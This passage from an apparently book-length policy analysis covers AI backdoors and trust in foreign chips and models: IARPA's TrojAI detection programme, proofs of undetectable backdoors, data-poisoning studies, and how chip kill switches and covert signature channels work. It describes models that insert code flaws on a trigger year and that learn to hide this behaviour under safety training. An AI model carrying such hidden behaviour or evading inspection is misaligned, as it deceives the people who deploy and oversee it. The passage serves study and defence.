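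That September, Kaspersky used its update system to replace its program on many American customers' computers with another company's antivirus, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the move and wanted to keep them protected, but some were astonished to find software they had never chosen. An expert who had read all of the old program's code in Zurich would have known that it could install updates, but not that an update would replace the program itself.

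## The American programme to detect hidden functions in AI models

Huawei's inspectors could read source code, but the recipient of an AI model gets billions of weights and often knows little about the data used to train it. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to find out whether experts could detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes good results on many small models and much less certainty about large ones.

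A model can learn to behave normally except when it meets a rare trigger, such as a mark in a picture, a phrase or a circumstance. This exception hardly affects its test scores, because the trigger almost never turns up in ordinary use. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave 2024.

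### How TrojAI tested the detectors

Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. NIST supplied the 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. Some were tiny networks that recognized malicious software, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion weights. Others classified traffic signs, found objects in photographs, answered questions about a text or steered simulated robots.

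For each round, NIST released some models for practice and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no internet connection, so nobody could study the secret models and adjust a detector by hand. The test roughly matched the situation of a recipient that has bought a model from a stranger and cannot see how it was trained.

The triggers became harder to find. In the early rounds, a coloured shape on a traffic sign made the model mistake the sign for another one. Later shapes worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. In an example from NIST, a model fails to detect a plane parked next to a red X.

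NIST also cut the number of practice models from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round. A recipient would usually have even fewer, because it gets one model from its rival and no similar models that it knows to be clean or rigged.

The main measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. NIST first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but the teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalties. AUC was a fairer test of whether a detector could tell the models apart. It is less useful to a recipient who has to decide about one model and needs a reliable probability, because a detector can rank models perfectly and still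 report a 20% chance of a backdoor when the correct figure is 2%.

### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Some teams wrote programs that looked for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. The programs calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and the largest weight, and learned from the practice models which patterns went with a backdoor. This method is fast and does not require running the model. But it gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor, with no evidence of what the backdoor does, and it works less well on large models, which have more room to absorb small changes.

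Other teams searched for the trigger itself. A program repeatedly alters ordinary inputs to find a small change that reliably produces the same suspicious output. If it finds one, the recipient can test it. The search takes much more computing power and usually depends on the trigger being small and always looking the same.

The table compares the AUC of one team's weight analysis with the best trigger-search result that Reese and colleagues list for the same round.

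| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic detection | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The trigger search did much better on object detection, but neither method did well on network traffic. A recipient could not have known in advance which kind of problem it had. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another, and that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long the developer had trained the model.

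Language models need a different kind of search, because there are too many possible trigger phrases to test them all. A team led by Purdue University looked for the hidden response instead. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and a model that has learned a fixed secret sentence will tend to complete it when given the beginning. The team's program, BAIT, tried every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checked whether an unusually predictable sentence followed. On 125 language models it achieved an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. It also got a perfect score in TrojAI's first language-model round.

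That round's test set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors all used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as responses. An attacker could instead use a subject, such as computer science, as the trigger and a general willingness to break rules as the response, as one group of researchers has shown. This helps to explain why Reese and colleagues, despite the perfect scores, call large language models a "security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

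### Unreliable backdoors, accidental ones and repairs

To qualify for the first language-model round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. Evaluators at Carnegie Mellon University also tested detection of less reliable backdoors, which an attacker might accept if the model will meet the trigger many times. They ran the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on 12 such models. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. In the same experiment on an earlier set of question-answering models, though, AUC had typically fallen by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to say how often a detector would fail, but a hostile supplier could run the same experiment before deciding which model to send.

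Detectors also often raised false alarms on clean models, because these can learn shortcuts by accident. A model whose training pictures show cows mostly on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut almost as if somebody had planted it. A recipient that confronted its supplier over such a shortcut might be accusing an honest company, much as Huawei's careless programming could have been mistaken for sabotage.

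From 2022 the programme also worked on repairing models, so that owners would not have to throw away expensive systems. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the proportion of the backdoor's effect removed by the proportion of normal performance kept. A repair that removed 90% of the effect and kept 90% of the performance would score 0.81. The best method for image models scored at least 0.94, but the highest score in the language-model results that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. They conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that an owner can never be certain a repaired model is clean.

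### What mathematicians have proved

Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but there are backdoors that no practical detector could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it work out how to change a few minor details of any application so that the model approves it.

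"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor to any model that a tester cannot discover by asking questions. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the key. In effect, the model checks whether an input carries a valid signature, and no feasible number of tests would produce one by accident. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one. A recipient using a hosted model can test it only by asking questions, because they see only the answers.

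The theorem covers much less when the recipient has the weights and can look inside the model. It applies to two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve, as is assumed, nobody can then distinguish the rigged model from one that has not been tampered with in a practical amount of time, even with all its weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods, so it does not show whether today's language models could be rigged this undetectably.

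The theorem is compatible with TrojAI's successes, because it shows that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. It also does not rule out disarming a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways of doing so:

- The supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the training correctly, using random numbers that the recipient provided or that both sides generated together. Such a proof takes far more work than the training alone. It also helps only if the supplier contributes nothing but computing power, whereas a state that accepts a rival's model usually wants the rival's expertise.
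- The recipient could train the model a little further and hope to disrupt the backdoor. But a supplier can build the signature type to survive this. Whether the type that resists inspection of the weights can also survive it is an open question.
- The recipient could add random noise to every input, which would blur the small changes that activate the backdoor. It would have to know roughly how large those changes are. A supplier that expects the noise can use larger ones, and enough noise to stop them might make the model useless.

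A newer theorem limits what an attacker can hide by tampering with training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell the model what to do with each input. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fitted this prediction.

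The result is less reassuring to a recipient than it seems. The defender needs examples of triggers, which it may not have until after an attack, and learning the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. A supplier that trains the model also controls the weights and the random numbers, so it can still use the methods Goldwasser and colleagues described. Kaneko's theorem is more useful against an outsider who can corrupt some of the data but nothing else.

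### How much bad data it takes

An outsider may need to corrupt very little of a model's training data to plant a hidden function. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models of different sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights, on data that included poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough.

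The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If all its training documents had been as long as the poisoned ones, there would have been about 155 million. An inspector who read a random million would come across fewer than two poisoned ones on average, and would still have to recognize them. Gibberish is easy to recognize, but an attacker with a serious purpose would choose something less conspicuous. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. A more elaborate one might take more examples, although Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger.

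Even an honest supplier may pass on a backdoor that a third party planted through the public web. Assurances about the supplier's intentions cannot rule this out, so the recipient has to include it in its estimate of the risk.

Adding clean data may make matters worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. But when they mixed in many more ordinary lists written for other users, a copy trained on the mix answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the contrast with the ordinary lists allowed the model to learn that the name mattered. A recipient can therefore screen two sets of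 training data separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still create a backdoor by combining them.

Clean training does not always strengthen a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Clarke and colleagues instead mixed clean examples with poisoned ones, and the strengthening effect was greatest when the two closely resembled each other.

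### What a clean result is worth

The value of a test depends on how many backdoors it misses, and the recipient can only estimate that. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. Its detector catches 70% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor and the detector would miss 30 of them. It would correctly pass 855 of the 900 clean ones. The probability that a model with a clean result has a backdoor is therefore

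30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%

This is a real improvement on 10%, though still above the 2.7% that the acceptance condition allowed in the earlier example without isolation.

Now suppose that the supplier knew about the detector and prepared for it, so that it catches only 10% of the backdoors. It would miss 90 out of 100, and the probability after a clean result becomes

90 / (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%

The recipient has learned almost nothing, even though it sees the same result. If it thinks the supplier is as likely to have prepared as not, its suspicion should fall only to about 6.6%.

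An alarm would also be inconclusive. The better detector would flag 70 backdoored models and 45 clean ones, so about 39% of its alarms would be false.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each catch 70% of backdoors and err independently, two clean results lower the estimated chance of a backdoor to about 1.1%. If the second detector misses exactly the same backdoors and raises the same false alarms as the first, the chance stays at 3.4%, as it was after one clean result. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams' detectors made different mistakes.

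NIST hid its test models so that the teams could not tailor their detectors to them. Similarly, the recipient of a model should keep at least one detector secret so that the supplier cannot tailor a backdoor to evade it. TrojAI was deliberately open, and by February 2025 NIST had put more than 14,000 models online. Researchers everywhere could use these models to improve their detectors, but a government could also use them to practise evading detection.

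### Safeguards that do not depend on detection

Because a clean test result may mean little, the recipient also needs protection that works when the detector fails. Isolating the model from networks prevents most spying and remote control, but it does not block triggers in the photographs or documents the model processes as part of its ordinary work. For example, a self-driving car with no network connection can still misread a stop sign that somebody has marked with a trigger.

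Limiting the model's authority reduces the damage from such a mistake. The recipient can let the model draft, translate or flag things while a person or a separate, simpler program decides what to do, and can withhold passwords and the power to issue orders. A backdoored translation system could still mislead an analyst, but it could not launch anything. This protection is weakest where people can't easily check the output, as with a subtle security flaw in a long piece of code, and checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of using the model.

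The most thorough safeguard is for the recipient to take only the supplier's published method and train a model from scratch, with its own data and random numbers. Nothing the supplier hid in its weights can then reach the recipient. Training the supplier's model further does not give the same protection. In the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and training against known bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better and hide the behaviour.

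Training from scratch is expensive, and a state that can afford it needs a rival's help less. The state would also have to guard against poisoned documents in its training data, since much of the text would probably come from the same public web the supplier used.

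## Nvidia's chips in China

Even a state that trains its own model needs chips, and many of the best AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company. In the summer of 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling one of its weaker chips in China. Within weeks, a Chinese regulator demanded to know whether someone abroad could track the chip or switch it off.

### The H20 comes back

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to comply with American export limits. It has about 15% of the raw computing performance of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that the US government barred from sale in China, but it has more and faster memory, which suits it to running trained models. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and relented in July. Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences and that the government had assured the company it would grant them. Nvidia expected to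 sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes an English translation of the notice. The CAC wrote that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had come to light and that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also wrote that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The CAC did not name the experts, identify a flaw or describe a test.

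Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read its users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Clipper is a good argument against Congress requiring such a mechanism, but a weaker answer to the CAC, which suspected a secret backdoor, because Washington had announced Clipper's openly. Huawei had offered the British its source code, but Reber did not offer Chinese engineers a look at the H20's design or firmware.

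The CAC could fine a company at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal security review would have been much worse. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. The CAC did not publish details of the problems it found. Geopolitechs notes that other companies also became wary of Micron.

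Chinese authorities were already sending companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20, although the CAC had not announced a review of Nvidia. People familiar with the notices said the warning was strongest for work connected with the government or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

### What Congress had proposed

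The lawmakers the CAC mentioned wanted to stop smuggling. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that could reveal whether they had been diverted to China. Senator Tom Cotton's version would give the Commerce Department 180 days to bring in location checks, and would make exporters report any chip found in the wrong place or tampered with. It would also provide for stronger protections later, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* points out that these might include remote kill switches.

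Later drafts required less. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, listed several acceptable mechanisms. Auditors could visit the buyer and count the chips, an American company that controlled the chips could certify that none was missing, or the chips could answer location queries from a trusted server, which is the only one of these options that requires the chips to do anything.

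The bill's supporters presented it as a way to sell more chips abroad. If American officials could verify where the chips were, they could approve more sales with less worry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that without location checks officials must either restrict exports broadly, which helps Chinese competitors, or approve them and accept large-scale smuggling.

Location checks would reassure Washington because they would keep working after the sale and the buyer could not forge the results. Beijing objected to them for the same reasons. The White House had also just published an AI plan that proposed using them to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern", chiefly China. A Chinese official reading the two documents could reasonably conclude that Washington intended to keep some control over chips that Chinese companies had paid for.

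The bill was still poor evidence that the H20 already contained a tracker, because Congress would have little need to require a function that Nvidia had already built in. An intelligence operation could have added one without most of Congress knowing, but then the bill would not be evidence for or against a tracker.

### Locating a chip, disabling it and spying through it

The CAC's notice mentioned both tracking and remote shutdown. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might also collect data and send it abroad. These functions require very different things from a chip.

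A location check requires the least. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with the key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds comes from at most 100*t* kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would therefore need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and would fail a check that allowed only ten. Its new owner could delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip could never seem nearer than it is.

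The location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Smugglers can defeat it by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a machine near the server, though a good design makes this difficult. They can also keep the chip offline, so that the exporter learns only that it has stopped responding.

Remote disabling requires firmware that can accept an order from outside, confirm who sent it and stop the chip. The owner must also be unable to reinstall older firmware that lacks this function. An owner can block the order by disconnecting the chip from outside networks. But a supplier could instead make a chip that runs only with a valid permit, and issue a new permit every few months. This chip would stop when its permit ran out, even if it was disconnected. It would need a clock or counter that the owner could not reset.

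To spy, the chip would have to pick out valuable data from what it processes and send it out of the building. The server's main processor normally handles outside traffic, so the chip would probably need help from other software, such as the driver that Nvidia supplies with it. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and network engineers would have a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size. An encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so its transfer would be much harder to notice.

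A dishonest designer could hide those 32 bytes in the replies to location checks. Many digital signatures contain a random number, which the chip could replace with a disguised piece of the stolen key. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the Sandia weapons laboratory, discovered this kind of channel in 1978, when the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them. He realized that the signatures meant to guarantee an honest count could carry a hidden message. A chip designer can prevent this by using signatures with only one valid form for each message, and the chip's owner can check every reply against the public half of the key.

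A recipient that feared only spying could therefore accept a location check if it could inspect the replies. Washington would still learn where the recipient's chips were, which may not matter much for a commercial data centre but would matter for a military one.

### Addicted to American technology

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave Beijing a different reason to worry on 15 July, just after Nvidia announced its return to China. He said in a television interview that the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chips and wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips". He said Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that goes with them. Quartz also quotes him as saying the Chinese "still rely upon it".

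Some Chinese leaders found the remarks "insulting", according to a Financial Times report summarized by OODA Loop. The word "addicted" was a particularly bad choice in a country that had fought two wars with Britain over the opium trade. The Financial Times reported that the comments had intensified China's efforts to move away from foreign chips.

Under the acceptance condition, B > pL + D, Lutnick's remarks should have lowered Beijing's estimate of p, the probability of a hidden function. A supplier that wants customers for decades has a strong reason not to risk losing them by installing a backdoor they might find. But the remarks also gave Beijing good reason to raise its estimate of D, the harm from dependence, because an American minister had just described dependence as the purpose of the sale. Washington had also shown in April that it could cut off H20 supplies whenever it liked.

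The dependence comes largely from software. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a set of tools for programming its chips to do thousands of calculations at once. Developers can write instructions in CUDA, but more often they use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls on Nvidia's ready-made libraries for multiplying matrices and passing data between chips. Nvidia's engineers have spent years adapting these libraries to each new generation of its hardware. The libraries do not run on Huawei's AI chips, which use Huawei's own software. Nvidia's licence terms also forbid developers to translate the output of its tools for other companies' chips.

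A company that switches to Huawei can keep most of its PyTorch code, but it has to rewrite the parts its engineers tuned for Nvidia, find out why some calculations run slower, and check that small differences in rounding have not damaged the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that chips with the same performance cost 100 from Nvidia and 80 from Huawei. If switching costs another 30, the company will stay with Nvidia, and each year its engineers will write more code that it would have to convert.

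But if the company expects Washington to cut off Nvidia's sales before its next purchase, it will have to pay the 30 soon anyway and may as well start now. Lutnick's strategy therefore works only while Chinese buyers believe they can keep buying from Nvidia. Each American ban, and each public boast about the leverage, gives them a reason to pay for the switch.

An H20 without a kill switch keeps working after an embargo, unlike an AI service that the supplier can withdraw overnight. A Chinese company would lose access to new chips, spare parts and software support, but it would keep the computing power it already had. The embargo's effect would grow over several years as the old chips wore out and competitors elsewhere bought faster ones.

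### What was Beijing worried about?

The public case for a backdoor in the H20 rests on the CAC's notice. According to CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice, but even he treated the backdoor risks as unconfirmed when he discussed their consequences.

Later events supported part of the notice's claims about the technology. By December 2025 Nvidia had built and demonstrated software that could identify the country a chip was running in, according to Zhitong Finance's *Nvidia (NVDA.US) plans to introduce chip "location tracking" technology*. The software used the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the bill's tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this",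 according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry association Nvidia belongs to had called the same requirements "potentially infeasible". So the CAC's experts were roughly right about what Nvidia could do, but customers could choose whether to install the software, and its existence does not show that the H20 had a hidden tracker or a kill switch.

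The H20's design is also some evidence against a backdoor. It is basically the same as that of the H100, which American companies had installed in huge numbers, so a flaw that any skilled attacker could exploit would have endangered them too. This does not rule out a backdoor like the one in Dual EC, which only someone with a secret key can exploit.

Some of Beijing's behaviour fits a real concern about security. The Ministry of State Security issued its warning before the summons, and the notices to companies were strictest about government work, where a hidden function would do the most harm. Chinese engineers could not have ruled out such a function by inspecting samples.

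The timing also suggests bargaining. The summons came a few days after American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). On 15 September, during another round of talks, Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions of an earlier takeover (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). A demand for documents is useful in bargaining because the government can drop it without admitting a mistake. But trade negotiations were so frequent in 2025 that almost any Chinese action against an American company would have happened near a round of talks.

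Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of what Beijing did afterwards than the security concern does. The Ministry of State Security had advised people in sensitive posts to use domestic chips, and Huawei and its competitors needed customers to improve. A backdoor warning helped them by giving private companies a reason to buy a Chinese chip that might be slower and harder to program. The security concern was probably real for government networks, but it hardly explains Beijing's treatment of ordinary internet companies, especially after Washington offered them a much better chip.

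### The H200 waits in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese buyers the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's raw computing performance. The American government would take 25% of the revenue. It later licensed nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a commentary that favours tighter controls. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that very few had arrived.

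That summer Beijing began to let some of the chips in. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" for Chinese AI developers but still aimed for self-sufficiency. By August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Reuters (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

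In November about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was thirty times as many as ByteDance and Tencent combined had received by August. The article's sources said the chips had piled up because Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology.

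Fear of backdoors does not explain these import rules well. If Beijing mainly feared that Washington could spy through Nvidia's chips or turn them off, it would have little reason to make Chinese companies run most of theirs abroad, where American officials can reach them more easily. Keeping the chips out of the mainland protects the domestic market for Chinese chips. It also keeps suspect hardware away from government networks, so security may have been a secondary reason.

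### Smuggled and rented chips

Meanwhile, Chinese buyers had been getting better chips illegally. A ChinaTechNews commentary reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The commentary also cites a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security has made evading the American controls a national priority. The ministry had warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips, but it evidently considered the chips worth having for some purposes.

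A smuggled chip may be safer for its owner than a licensed one, because Nvidia does not know who has it and so the owner is harder to single out. Anonymity would not protect the owner against a function built into every chip, and a mandatory location check would remove the advantage.

American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Investigators were also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had handled at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments.

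Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the Commerce Department delayed action against Megaspeed for months before adding it and six other companies to the Entity List, the export blacklist that already included Huawei.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without breaking the export rules, and did so on a large scale. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented chips provide a quarter of China's AI computing power, ChinaTechNews reports. The Commerce Department targeted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In an unusual statement, its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

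The rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above this threshold had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

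The new rule can cut a Chinese company off from its computing power even if the chips have no kill switch. A data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has to get the licence or turn the Chinese customer away. Beijing had encouraged this dependence by making companies keep most of their H200s abroad, though it also kept foreign chips from displacing Chinese ones at home.

American policymakers disagree about whether to use this leverage or preserve it. Huang argues that tighter controls will only speed up China's move to its own chips. Supporters of controls, including the AI company Anthropic, say that the American lead matters most in the next few years. Rhodium Group modelled both approaches. It estimates that with strict enforcement, the United States would have 12 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could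 be anywhere from 5 to 17. The low end assumes that China does well at making its own chips, so Huang's prediction could still come true under strict controls. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030.

### The bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was weaker by the time it left committee in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year, instead of 180 days, to impose the tracking requirement, and could choose among inspections, location queries and other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits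 for the same reason.

In July the bill's supporters got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The Megaspeed affair then gave it new momentum. On 8 December a senior House Republican published the text of a defence bill that would make businesses track their chips and give Congress power over exports of advanced ones. A former White House official quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) said the defence bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, to China for 18 months. The House could vote on it that week.

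If the tracking requirement becomes law in roughly the form the committee approved, the Commerce Department's choice of tracking method will matter a lot to foreign buyers. Inspectors can count chips in a Malaysian data centre without changing the hardware. Location queries would require each chip to carry a key and firmware that its owner does not control, and a Chinese regulator could then cite the American law as proof that the chips contain them.

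## Chinese open-weight models in American and allied hands

American companies were building products on Chinese AI models while Beijing was keeping most of Nvidia's chips out of mainland China. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi and run them without the developer's help. China is the supplier here, and most recipients are private firms.

### How the models spread

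The Chinese start-up DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that could reason through hard problems and reportedly cost far less to develop than its Western competitors. By September, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000%, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. Qwen has an even larger following among developers. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the largest such family on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

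Many people use these models without downloading them, because Western companies run the models for them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) found at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offered DeepSeek's latest model. Other companies build on the weights. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi.

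Price is part of the attraction. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. It cost up to 53% less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, but 41% more on one of the other two.

Chinese leaders present open release as a contribution to the world. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Xi also described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

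China benefits from open release too. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that Chinese developers cannot match American computing power, so they publish their models and let programmers around the world improve them. Such an obvious motive should make recipients less suspicious, but a supplier seeking access to foreign computers would also want its models to be popular.

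### Data, censorship and backdoors

People who worry about Chinese models may fear that their data will end up in China, that the answers will have a political slant, or that somebody has planted a backdoor. Running the model offline solves only the data problem.

DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to the company, and its privacy policy says it stores their data in China. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the app had also passed users' prompts, without their consent, to a company linked to ByteDance. None of this required a backdoor. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that people who run the weights themselves keep control of their data. People who use Amazon's copy entrust their data to Amazon.

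Training puts political slant into the weights, so it comes with every copy, and a backdoor would too.

| Risk | Developer's own app | Copy run by a Western company | Copy run offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Yes | Not normally, though the host receives it | No |
| Political slant | Yes, perhaps with extra filters | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate backdoor | Possible, and the developer can change the model at any time | Possible | Possible, but it cannot send anything out |

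The middle column is less reassuring if the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. A backdoored agent could send files to China by itself, even from an American data centre.

### What the government evaluations found

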